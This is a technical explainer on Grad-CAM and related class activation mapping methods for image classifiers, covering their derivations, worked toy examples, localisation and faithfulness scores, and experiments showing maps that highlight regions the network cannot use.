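# Multi-layer and augmentation-based refinements of Grad-CAM saliency maps, and what they can and cannot guarantee

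## How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap, and how heatmaps are scored

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) explains the output of an image classifier. Given a photograph and a class such as "dog", it produces a saliency map, or heatmap, which is an array of scores for how important each region of the photograph is to the network's "dog" output. The method needs no retraining and only one backward pass through the network, which largely explains its popularity. Its maps are blurry, however, and many later methods try to sharpen them by combining several layers of the network, averaging over altered copies of the photograph, tracing importance back to single pixels, or fitting the map to edges in the picture. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers that propose, refine or analyse such maps, and warned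 that a map can look sharp and still misrepresent what the network relied on.

### From pixels to a class score

A colour photograph reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides filters over its input. Each filter is a small block of weights, often three cells wide and three high. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers they cover, adds the products and writes the sum into a new grid, which is that filter's feature map, or channel. A filter with negative weights on its left side and positive ones on its right gives large values where the picture changes from dark to light, going from left to right, so its feature map shows where those edges are. The network learns the weights during training. It usually then applies a ReLU to the feature map, a function that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

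A convolutional network stacks many such layers, each working on the feature maps of the one before. Some layers move their filters two positions at a time, and some pooling steps keep one value from each small block. Both shrink the grid. In the widely used ResNet-50, a photograph 224 pixels wide ends up as a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 2,048 channels. Early filters respond to edges and colours, and later ones to objects and body parts, according to earlier work summarised in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016).

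The last part of the network turns the final channels into one number per class, called the class score. A function called softmax then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one, but Grad-CAM normally uses the score before that step. This matters because the probability of "dog" also falls when the score for "cat" rises, so the probability's gradient mixes evidence about both.

A gradient is a rate of change. If raising the activation in one cell by 0.01 raises the dog score by 0.02, the gradient of the dog score at that cell is 2. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradients for all cells of a layer in a single backward pass. Gradients describe only the effect of small changes around the current image's activations. Removing a cell's activation entirely can change the score a lot even if the gradient there is near zero.

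### CAM, the method that Grad-CAM generalises

Grad-CAM's predecessor, class activation mapping or CAM, works only for networks that end in a particular way. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks in which global average pooling follows the last convolutional layer: the network reduces each channel to its average over all cells, and then computes each class score as a weighted sum of those averages. Write $a_k(p)$ for the activation of channel $k$ at cell $p$ and $w_k^c$ for the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out the constant that turns a sum into an average, and a bias term that Zhou and colleagues set to zero, the class score is

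$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \Big(\sum_p a_k(p)\Big) = \sum_p \underbrace{\Big(\sum_k w_k^c\, a_k(p)\Big)}_{M_c(p)}$$

The two expressions differ only in the order of addition. The first adds over cells and then over channels, as the network does. The second adds over channels first, which leaves one number per cell. This grid of numbers, $M_c$, is the CAM heatmap. Its values add up exactly to the class score, a property called completeness. CAM has this property because the network computes the class score by adding the same terms.

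CAM requires a particular architecture. VGG-16, a popular network of the time, has several fully connected layers after its last convolution, and these mix all positions together. To apply CAM, Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with global average pooling and retrained the network. This raised a VGG network's error rate on the ImageNet benchmark from 31.2% to 33.4%. The resulting map is also, strictly speaking, an explanation of the altered network rather than the original.

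### Grad-CAM, step by step

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016; published at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2017) removed the need to change the network's architecture. It computes the channel weights from gradients instead of reading them off the classifier, as CAM does, so it works for any convolutional network that allows backpropagation.

Call the activation of channel $k$ at cell $(i,j)$ $A_{ij}^k$, the class score $y^c$, and the number of cells $Z$. The first step averages the gradient over each channel:

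$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The result is one number per channel, positive if a general rise in that channel would push the class score up and negative if it would push the score down. The second step takes the weighted sum of the channels, and the third applies a ReLU to it:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Finally comes upsampling, the enlargement of this small map to the size of the image.

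A toy example with two channels, each a two-by-two grid, shows the whole calculation. Semicolons separate the rows of each grid. Channel 1 is (1, 0; 0, 0), with a mean gradient of 2, and channel 2 is (0, 0; 0, 3), with a mean gradient of -1. Multiplying each channel by its mean gradient gives (2, 0; 0, 0) and (0, 0; 0, -3), which sum to (2, 0; 0, -3). The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so the Grad-CAM map is (2, 0; 0, 0). The map marks the top left of the image as supporting the class and leaves the other three cells blank. Two of those cells had no activation in either channel, but the bottom right held evidence against the class, and its value of -3 was the largest in magnitude in the sum.

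The ReLU discards negative cells because, Selvaraju and colleagues reason, they probably belong to other classes in the picture. They tested this choice on ImageNet localisation by keeping the parts of the map above 15% of its maximum and drawing a box around the largest connected patch. An image counted as an error if the network named the wrong class or the box overlapped too little with the one a person drew. The error was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. Reversing the sign of all the gradients before averaging recovers the discarded evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation, a map of the regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class. In the toy case the weights become -2 and 1, and the map becomes (0, 0; 0, 3).

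On a network that CAM can handle, Grad-CAM produces the same map up to scale, before the ReLU. The score there is a weighted sum of channel averages, so the gradient at every cell of channel $k$ is the same number, $w_k^c/Z$, and so is its mean. A constant factor disappears when software rescales the map for display. On other networks the gradient varies from cell to cell, and the average hides the variation. In the toy case a mean of 2 could come from gradients of (2, 2; 2, 2), or from (0, 0; 0, 8), where the gradient is zero at the only cell in which channel 1 is active. Grad-CAM gives channel 1 the same weight in both cases. (HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each activation by its own gradient, would not.)

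In the localisation contest, Grad-CAM did about as well as CAM without changing the network, which was its main advantage. When only the network's first guess counted, Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG-16 had an error of 56.51%, against 57.20% for CAM on the retrained version. With five guesses allowed, CAM was slightly ahead, at 45.14% against 46.41%. These figures come from an evaluation that uses ten crops of each image, which is why Grad-CAM's error is lower here than in the test of the ReLU.

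### Why the map is coarse

A map has one value for each grid cell of the layer it comes from. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, a 7-by-7 grid has cells 32 pixels wide, so 49 values cover 50,176 pixels. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has a finer grid of 14 by 14 cells, each 16 pixels wide. Even at that resolution, a map can miss thin objects. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph in which the map fails to pick out the bicycles, and they suspect the map's low resolution is the cause.

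Upsampling hides the grid but adds no information. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, smoothly blends the values of neighbouring cells between their centres. Halfway between a cell with value 2 and one with value 0, the enlarged map shows 1, although the network never produced a number for that spot. The blobs in published figures get their shape from this interpolation, so their outlines are not evidence about the outline of anything in the photograph. Colours can also mislead, because software normally stretches each map to a fixed range before display, which can make a weak map look as vivid as a strong one.

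One way to make the heatmap finer is to use a last convolutional layer with a finer grid. Zhou and colleagues removed several layers from GoogLeNet, another standard network, to raise its final grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14, then added a new convolutional layer and retrained. With five guesses allowed per image, the localisation error fell from 49.34% to 43.00%, while the classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. They attribute the better localisation to the finer grid, though the networks also differ in other ways.

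The other obvious remedy is to leave the network unchanged and compute the map at an earlier layer, where the grid is finer. Selvaraju and colleagues tried this for the class "tiger cat" on VGG-16 and AlexNet, and found that localisation got steadily worse as they moved towards the input. An early channel that responds to vertical edges is active along the cat, the dog beside it and the door frame behind them. Grad-CAM gives that channel a single weight, which scales the cat's edges and the door's equally. Class information enters the map only through these weights, and no weighted sum of edge channels can pick out a cat. The individual gradients at an early layer do differ between the cat and the door frame, because later layers treat the two places differently, but Grad-CAM averages the gradients across positions and loses that difference. Gradients at such early layers also tend to be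 noisy.

So there's a trade-off, with class information at one end of the network and fine position at the other. Refinements of Grad-CAM act on it in three places:

- **The layers.** LayerCAM and its relatives compute maps at several depths, usually with a weight for each cell in place of a weight for each channel, and fuse them into one.
- **The copies of the input.** Augmented Grad-CAM, for example, makes a coarse map for each of many rotated or shifted copies of the image and combines them, on the idea that the coarse grid falls differently on each copy.
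- **The path back to the pixels.** These methods replace plain enlargement with something that has detail of its own, such as relevance passed backwards through the network or the visible edges of the image. The original paper already contains one. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged heatmap, pixel by pixel, by a fine-grained map from guided backpropagation, a procedure that carries gradients back to the pixels and drops the negative ones at every ReLU.

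### Vision transformers

Many current image models, such as vision transformers, have no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers, called a token. Its layers then use attention, through which each token can draw information from every other. In the common model ViT-B/16, a 224-by-224-pixel image yields 196 patch tokens and one extra class token that has no position. As *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes, Grad-CAM users usually drop the class token, arrange the other 196 in a 14-by-14 grid, and treat the 768 numbers in each token as 768 channels. The remaining steps, including bilinear enlargement, are the same as for a convolutional network.

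*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out that even the original CAM formula applies unchanged to transformers that average their patch tokens before classifying. The standard ViT-B/16 classifies from the class token instead. The patch tokens that leave its last block don't affect the class score, so their gradients are all zero, and Grad-CAM has to take its features from earlier in the network.

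The user chooses where in a vision transformer to apply Grad-CAM. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six candidate locations inside a single transformer block, including the attention matrices, the outputs of the attention heads and the normalised tokens before attention. A popular software library uses the normalised tokens. Each choice gives the heatmap a different mathematical meaning. Wall and colleagues found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or something close to it to vision transformers, and most don't fully explain how they adapted it. Arranging the tokens in a square can also mislead, because attention mixes information across the whole image, and a token deep in the network may carry a good deal of information from other patches.

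### Where the object is, and what the network used

A heatmap can be scored on localisation or faithfulness. Localisation is how well the map agrees with a human annotation of where the object is, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a car on a road. If a network has learned to recognise cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful map must highlight the road, which will lower its score against a box around the car.

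Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. A map that highlights hair is useless for finding a stethoscope, but the original maps were still useful because they apparently showed what the network based its decisions on.

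Localization can be scored against boxes that people draw around objects, but faithfulness has to be measured indirectly because nobody can mark the evidence a network relied on. Each study therefore has to define its own measure. Selvaraju and colleagues describe faithfulness as the ability to accurately explain the function that the model has learned. To measure it, they masked patches of an image, recorded how much the class score changed, and checked whether the patches that changed it most also had high values in the map. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

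### The scores

Four common scores measure localisation, and the toy map (2, 0; 0, 0) can illustrate all of them. Suppose a person has drawn a box around the top two cells.

The **pointing game** score is the share of images in which the map's highest point falls inside the annotated object, regardless of how much of the object the map covers. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the metric, computed this share for each object category and then averaged over categories. They also allowed a 15-pixel margin around the object, to be fair to CAM maps only seven cells across. The toy map counts as a hit.

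**Energy share** is the sum of the map's values inside the annotation divided by the sum of all its values. It is also called the energy-based pointing game. *SS-CAM* (2020) gives the formula and credits the idea to an earlier method, Score-CAM. For the toy map, the share is 2 out of 2, or 100%.

**Lift over chance.** A map that spreads its energy evenly over the image puts 44% of that energy inside an object that fills 44% of the image. To correct for this, *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) divides the energy share by the fraction of the image that the object covers. The result is the lift, which is 1 for an even map. The toy map's lift is 100% divided by 50%, or 2, the highest possible for a box of that size.

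**IoU.** Intersection over union measures the overlap of two regions by dividing the area they share by the area that at least one of them covers. A heatmap therefore scores well only if it covers the object and little else. Because a heatmap has no border, computing its IoU requires a threshold, which Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues set at half the maximum. That leaves only the top-left cell of the toy map. The shared area is one cell and the combined area is two, so the IoU is 0.5.

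If the person had drawn the box around the bottom two cells, the toy map would have scored zero on all four, but its faithfulness would not have changed.

For faithfulness the usual pair is deletion and insertion, both from Petsiuk and colleagues, who track the class probability.

The **deletion** test removes pixels from the image, from most to least important according to the heatmap, and plots the class score against the fraction removed. The result is the area under this curve. If the pixels ranked highest are the ones the network used, the score drops sharply early on and the area is small, so lower is better.

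The **insertion** test starts from an image with its detail removed and restores pixels in the same order. The score should rise early, and a larger area under the score curve is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues remove pixels differently for the two metrics. For deletion, they set removed pixels to a constant value instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because pixels restored to a plain canvas would form a region with a sharp outline, and the classifier might mistake an oval one for a balloon.

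The **weight-randomisation test**, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. It doesn't measure localisation or how well the map ranks the evidence. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, recomputes the map and measures its similarity to the original, for instance by rank correlation. The cascading version randomises layers cumulatively, from the classifier down towards the input, while another version randomises a single layer at a time and leaves the others intact. If a map hardly changes when the weights are randomised, it can't be explaining anything the network learned from training.

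## What can be proved about a map from one layer

A weight-randomisation test can show that a map depends little on what the network learned. A map that passes may still locate the evidence incorrectly, and this is hard to detect in experiments on photographs because the correct map is unknown. For a network small enough to work through by hand, we can calculate the correct map and compare the two.

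### A map that peaks on an ignored cell

Suppose a network's last convolutional layer has a single channel on a two-by-two grid, with activations (2, 1; 0, 3). The classifier reads only the top-left cell and multiplies it by 4, so the class score is 8 and the other three cells cannot affect it.

The gradient is (4, 0; 0, 0). Grad-CAM averages it to 1, multiplies the channel by 1 and returns (2, 1; 0, 3). The highest value in this map is the 3 at the bottom right, in a cell that has no effect on the score. The values also add up to 6, while the score is 8. Element-wise weighting, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient, returns (8, 0; 0, 0). This map adds up to the score and is nonzero only in the cell that affects it.

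If the classifier instead averages the four cells and multiplies the average by 4, the score becomes 6 and the gradient is 1 everywhere. Grad-CAM returns the same map, (2, 1; 0, 3), which is now exactly right because each cell contributes its own activation to the score. The two networks use the channel quite differently, but Grad-CAM keeps only the mean gradient, which is 1 in both.

### Completeness, sensitivity and zero for unused cells

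The example involves three properties people have asked of these maps. The first is completeness, which requires the map's values to add up to the class score. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, call it conservation. Completeness applies to the map before the final ReLU. A map of (2, 0; 0, -3) adds up to -1, but after the ReLU it adds up to 2, and rescaling for display changes the total again. So the values in a published heatmap usually don't add up to the score, even if the method is complete.

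Sensitivity, in its usual form, requires the value assigned to a feature to equal the change in output when that feature is removed, normally by setting it to zero. Fu and colleagues apply this to whole channels, so a channel's total contribution to the map should equal the drop in the class score when that channel is set to zero. In the first toy network, removing the only channel lowers the score from 8 to 0, so the channel should contribute 8, but under Grad-CAM it contributes 6.

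The third property is that any region that cannot affect the score has a value of zero. A map can satisfy the other two properties exactly and still violate this one.

Fu and colleagues also list two properties that they don't try to achieve. Continuity means that nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs get nearly identical maps, and implementation invariance means that any two networks that compute the same function get the same map. Grad-CAM-type maps generally have neither property, because their gradients can jump between neighbouring inputs and the map depends on which internal layer the user picks.

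### XGrad-CAM: one weight per channel, derived from axioms

XGrad-CAM, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, keeps Grad-CAM's form of one weight per channel and asks which weights come closest to satisfying completeness and sensitivity. The derivation starts from a fact about networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs and pooling steps. Such a network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off, and a linear function equals its gradient times its input plus a constant. At any layer, therefore,

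$$y^c = \sum_k \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\, A_{ij}^k + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ collects the bias terms of all later layers, each multiplied by the gradient of the score at its unit. Fu and colleagues prove this by induction, working back from the output.

They then add up the errors in sensitivity and completeness and look for the weights that make the sum smallest. Two terms stand in the way. One is $\epsilon$, and the other describes how removing one channel changes the gradients of the remaining channels and the bias contribution. Across 1,000 images, both were small on average in the last spatial layers of five standard networks, so the derivation drops them. (In shallow layers they were large, and the derivation doesn't hold there.) What remains has a simple solution:

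$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A_{ij}^k}{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k}\, \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

This is still an average of the channel's gradients, but cells with higher activations count for more.

In the first toy network, the four cells count for 1/3, 1/6, 0 and 1/2, so the weight is 4/3 and the map is (2.67, 1.33; 0, 4). The map sums to 8, which equals the channel's contribution. Both axioms hold exactly, but the map still peaks at the bottom right. This is because both axioms concern totals, and a single weight rescales a channel without changing its shape.

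On VGG-16, Fu and colleagues measured how far each method departs from the axioms, relative to the scores involved. The sensitivity error was 0.313 for Grad-CAM and 0.085 for XGrad-CAM, and the completeness error was 0.303 and 0.051, respectively. Ablation-CAM, which removes each channel in turn and records the drop in score, has no sensitivity error by construction, but it took 0.735 seconds per image, compared with 0.021 for XGrad-CAM.

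The maps themselves improved much less. Masking the top fifth of the map reduced the class probability by an average of 46.9% for Grad-CAM and 49.1% for XGrad-CAM. The largest reduction, 49.4%, came from Grad-CAM++, a variant built on positive gradients that breaks both axioms badly. Grad-CAM++ did poorly on a different test, in which five people judged from visualisations of 100 two-class images which class the method had highlighted. They were right about 31% of the time for Grad-CAM++ and about 70% for both Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM.

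XGrad-CAM divides by the sum of a channel's activations. This is safe after a ReLU, which leaves no negative values, but some newer networks use Swish, a smooth alternative that allows small negative values. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested XGrad-CAM on such a network, trained to recognise brain tumours in MRI scans, at a layer whose values could be negative. XGrad-CAM's lift was 0.65, below the chance level of 1, compared with 1.65 for Grad-CAM. The highest point of XGrad-CAM's map fell inside the tumour in 7.2% of images, compared with 19.9% for Grad-CAM. On everyday photographs, with a related network, XGrad-CAM's lift was 1.14 and Grad-CAM's was 1.53.

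XGrad-CAM goes wrong if the toy channel's activations change to (1.9, -2; 0, 0) and the classifier still uses only the first cell, with weight 4. The score is 7.6 and the activations add up to -0.1, so the XGrad-CAM weight is -76 and the map is (-144.4, 152; 0, 0). The map adds up to 7.6, as completeness requires, but it marks the only cell the classifier uses as strong evidence against the class and an ignored cell as strong evidence for it. In a network with many channels, values this large would also outweigh the other channels' contributions to the map. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues do not treat the result as a flaw of XGrad-CAM in the ReLU networks for which it was derived.

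The same problem can occur in ReLU networks if the user picks a layer just before the ReLU. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, measured the "average drop", the percentage by which the class probability falls when the network receives the image multiplied by its heatmap, so lower is better. On ResNet-50, XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM give the same map at the final ReLU, with an average drop of 13.8. At the last convolution, which comes shortly before that ReLU, the average drop was 16.9 for Grad-CAM and 40.0 for XGrad-CAM. Cai doesn't explain the difference, but a likely cause is division by a sum near zero, since values at that point can be negative.

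### ShapleyCAM: cells as players in a game

In XGrad-CAM's axioms, credit is assigned to channels. Cai assigns it to cells instead, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Each player is a cell, made up of the activations of all channels at one position. The worth of a set of cells is the network's output when all the other cells are set to zero. A cell's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the output when it joins the set, averaged over every order in which the cells could be added.

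This rule is the only one that satisfies these four axioms. A "dummy player", one that never adds anything, gets zero. Two players that always add the same amount get the same value. The values add up to the worth of the full set minus that of the empty set, which is a form of completeness. If one game is a weighted sum of two others, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs. Grad-CAM breaks the first three axioms in the first toy network. Three of the four cells there are dummies, so they should get zero by the first axiom and equal values by the second, but they get 1, 0 and 3. The map adds up to 6 instead of 8, which breaks the third.

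Exact Shapley values for a 7-by-7 grid would require the network's output for $2^{49}$ sets of cells, more than 500 trillion. Cai therefore replaces the network with a Taylor expansion, a polynomial that matches it closely near the current activations. If the polynomial has only a linear term, each cell adds the same amount whichever other cells are present. That amount is the cell's activations times their gradients, summed over channels. HiResCAM uses this element-wise weighting, so it returns the Shapley values of a linear approximation of the network. Grad-CAM uses the same gradients but averages them over each channel. Cai presents the averaging as a trade-off, because gradients can be noisy and the feature maps preserve the layout of the image more dependably.

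ShapleyCAM adds the quadratic term. Write $U$ for the output being explained, $X$ for all activations of the layer in one long vector and $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The value of cell $j$ is then

$$\phi_j = \sum_k \Big[\nabla U - \tfrac{1}{2} H X\Big]_j^k A_j^k$$

The quadratic correction matters when cells interact. Suppose two cells both have an activation of 3 and the output is their product, 9. Either cell alone produces an output of 0, so a fair division gives each 4.5. The gradient at each cell is 3, so element-wise weighting gives each cell 9, a total of 18. The correction lowers each gradient from 3 to 1.5, which gives each cell 4.5. It requires one additional backward pass. For 50,000 images on ResNet-50, ShapleyCAM took 40 minutes and Grad-CAM took 30.

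The axioms hold exactly for the polynomial but only approximately for the network. The expansion is accurate near the current activations, while the Shapley value also depends on the score far from them, when most cells are zero. ShapleyCAM also averages its corrected weights over each channel, as Grad-CAM does, so its maps generally don't contain Shapley values. A second version, ShapleyCAM-H, keeps a separate weight for each cell. In the first toy network, the class score is linear and its Hessian is zero, so applying ShapleyCAM to that score gives (2, 1; 0, 3), the same wrong map as Grad-CAM.

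In fact the class score of any ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Curvature has to come from the softmax. Cai explains the sum of the class score and the logarithm of the class probability, and supports this choice with a theorem. Let $E_c$ be the Grad-CAM map for class $c$ before the ReLU, computed from the class score, and $p^c$ the probability of that class. Applying Grad-CAM to the probability instead gives

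$$p^c \sum_{k \neq c} p^k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

The probability map thus subtracts the maps of competing classes, which removes regions that support the classes equally. But it shrinks towards zero when the network is nearly certain. On a photograph that ResNet-18 labelled "axolotl" with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, the probability map failed to highlight the animal. Including the class score in the sum keeps the map from vanishing.

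The measured gains are tiny. On ResNet-50, at the layer before pooling, ShapleyCAM raised a composite of three scores from 78.64 to 78.77, while the average drop worsened very slightly, from 13.84 to 13.85. Cai warns that such scores can mislead, since a dummy method that gives nearly every pixel the same weight gets near-perfect scores on several of them. At an earlier layer in the last block of Swin transformers, most of the methods tested, including ShapleyCAM, did not beat random channel weights. Cai suggests that polynomials may approximate attention poorly.

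### What HiResCAM proves, and for which networks

HiResCAM is element-wise weighting followed by the usual sum over channels. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proved that its map is exact for one family of networks, those in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The map must come from that last convolutional layer. The classifier then has a separate weight for each channel at each cell, and the class score is

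$$y^c = \sum_{i,j} \Big(\sum_k w_{ij}^{c,k}\, A_{ij}^k\Big) + b^c$$

The gradient at each position is the weight, so the expression in brackets is the cell's HiResCAM value. Reordering the sum, as in the proof for CAM, shows that the map has all three properties before the ReLU. The map adds up to the class score minus the bias $b^c$. Each cell's value is the amount by which the score would fall if the cell were set to zero. Any cell that the classifier does not use gets a value of zero.

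With global average pooling between the convolutions and the linear layer, all gradients within a channel are equal, which is also why Grad-CAM matches CAM there. Each gradient therefore equals the channel's mean gradient, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM are identical. Fu and colleagues prove that XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM also match them in this case. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end this way. Switching from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM at the final layer of a standard ResNet-50 therefore doesn't change the map, and the HiResCAM guarantee covers Grad-CAM there too.

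Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, or for maps taken from earlier layers. One property does survive in any network. If the score cannot depend on a cell, the gradient there is exactly zero, and so is the HiResCAM value. The size of the other values can be wrong. Consider a score of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$, where a single cell has activation $a = 3$. The score is 1, and it would fall to 0 if the cell were zero. Yet the gradient at $a = 3$ is zero, because the ReLU is switched off, so HiResCAM leaves blank the only cell that matters. The network's biases account for the entire score. (SVD-Fusion CAM, which Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues built by keeping only the strongest patterns in the gradients, has a proved bound on its first-order error in place of an exact identity, and impossibility theorems limit what completeness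 can deliver even when it holds.)

To compare the two methods on photographs, Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling step. They measured the distance between each map and the true contributions of the cells. The distance was zero for HiResCAM, as the proof guarantees. For Grad-CAM, the average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 across the 20 object classes and the two networks.

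Grad-CAM did better by other standards. On the ResNet variant, its overlap with human outlines of the objects was 31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM. Five online workers also compared each of 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had made each map. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the named object. Draelos and Carin think that Grad-CAM tends to expand the highlighted area beyond what the network used. If the extra area covers more of the object, the localisation score improves even though the map is a worse explanation of what the network used. The expansion can also be harmful. In chest scans where a network had reported lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

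### Grad-CAM on a network with a blind region

One toy example doesn't show how common the problem is. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) proved that the error should be expected in a small network with random weights, then looked for it in a trained network.

Their small network takes a greyscale image, applies $V$ filters and a ReLU, keeps the largest value in each small block (max pooling), and computes the class score with one linear layer. They set to zero every weight that connects the score to the lower half of the pooled grid, so the score cannot depend on that half. All other weights, including those in the filters, are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at any cell satisfies

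$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big] \;\geq\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m \rVert_2$$

Here $h \times w$ is the size of the grid before pooling, $h' \times w'$ is its size afterwards, and $m$ is the patch of the image that the filters cover at that cell. The last factor is the square root of the sum of the patch's squared pixel values. The bound is above zero wherever the patch isn't completely black, and it is the same for cells in the half that the classifier uses and in the half that it doesn't.

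The proof starts from Grad-CAM's weight for a channel, which is the sum of the classifier's remaining weights for that channel, divided by the number of cells. This weight is a normal variable with mean zero and is independent of the activations. For given filters, the weighted sum of channels at a cell is therefore also normal with mean zero, and it varies more where the activations are larger. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average becomes positive. The proof then uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, to turn this average into a simple lower bound. The 20 comes from this last step.

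In any one random network, an active cell in the blind half is as likely to be blank as highlighted, so the theorem does not guarantee that a particular network's map will highlight it. The theorem covers only untrained networks with a single linear layer at the end. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, in certain regimes, networks stay close to their initial weights during training, but they treat whether the result extends to trained networks as an open question and test it by experiment.

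For the experiment, they removed VGG-16's last pooling step, leaving a final grid of 14 by 14 cells, and permanently zeroed the first fully connected layer's weights for the bottom nine rows. As a result, the lowest 54 rows of pixels in a 224-by-224 image (24% of its area), which they call the dead zone, cannot affect the output. After training on ImageNet, the network's top prediction was correct for 66.5% of validation images, against 71.5% for the same network without the zeroed weights. The drop is modest, probably because ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject in the middle.

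They then made two sets of 100 images, one per animal class, with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the dead zone. For STACK-MIX they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. This leaves a visible seam, so for STACK-GEN they had an image generator draw one animal stacked on top of another and cropped the result to fit. Both sets are a hard test for any method with one weight per channel, because the channels that respond to the visible animal's species get high weights and are also active on the animal below.

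The score is the norm (the square root of the sum of squared values) of the map inside the dead zone, as a percentage of the norm of the whole map. A correct map scores 0, and a uniform map would score about 49, because the dead zone covers 24% of the map and the square root of 0.24 is about 0.49.

| Method | What weights the activations | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | the gradient at each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |
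| Score-CAM | class score when the channel masks the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | fall in score when the channel is removed | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | mean gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | mean gradient, weighted by activation | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | positive gradients, scaled by higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | weights tuned to keep the masked image's score high | 32.7 | 32.0 |
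| Eigen-CAM | main pattern in the activations, regardless of class | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method that uses one weight per channel highlighted the dead zone to some extent. Better weights hardly helped. Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM, which measure each channel's effect by rerunning the network, scored only slightly lower than Grad-CAM, and the axiom-based XGrad-CAM scored slightly higher. Eigen-CAM did no better than a uniform map.

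A Grad-CAM score of 22.7 is less extreme than it sounds because the norm involves squares. A map with exactly that score has about 5% of its total squared value in the dead zone. The scores also varied widely between images (the paper gives 22.7 ± 13.4). Few real networks are built to ignore a region of the image, so the experiment proves that the error can occur in a trained, reasonably accurate network but doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary ones.

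HiResCAM's proof doesn't apply to this network, which has several fully connected layers. HiResCAM still scores zero here because the weaker property holds everywhere and the masked weights make the gradient exactly zero in the bottom nine rows of the grid.

### From cells to pixels

HiResCAM has the opposite problem in the same experiment. Its maps are blank over the lower 61% of the image, although only the lowest 24% cannot affect the network's score. The 37% just above that can affect it but is never highlighted, whatever it contains.

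The cause is the receptive field, the block of pixels that can affect a given cell. In VGG-16, a cell in the first layer depends on a block 3 pixels wide. Each later convolution widens the block, and each pooling step doubles the amount that every following convolution adds. By the last convolutional layer, the receptive field is 196 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. But neighbouring cells are only 16 pixels apart, and upsampling displays each cell's value over an area of roughly that width.

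This explains both percentages. The fifth row of the grid, centred near pixel row 72, is the lowest that the masked network uses. Its receptive field extends 98 pixels further down, to row 170, so the dead zone starts at row 171. On the displayed map, the fifth row's influence fades out at the centre of the sixth, around row 88, and everything below is blank. An animal's paws at row 150 can raise the activation of a cell in the fifth row, and through it the class score. HiResCAM calculates that cell's contribution correctly, but the display shows it about 80 pixels above the paws.

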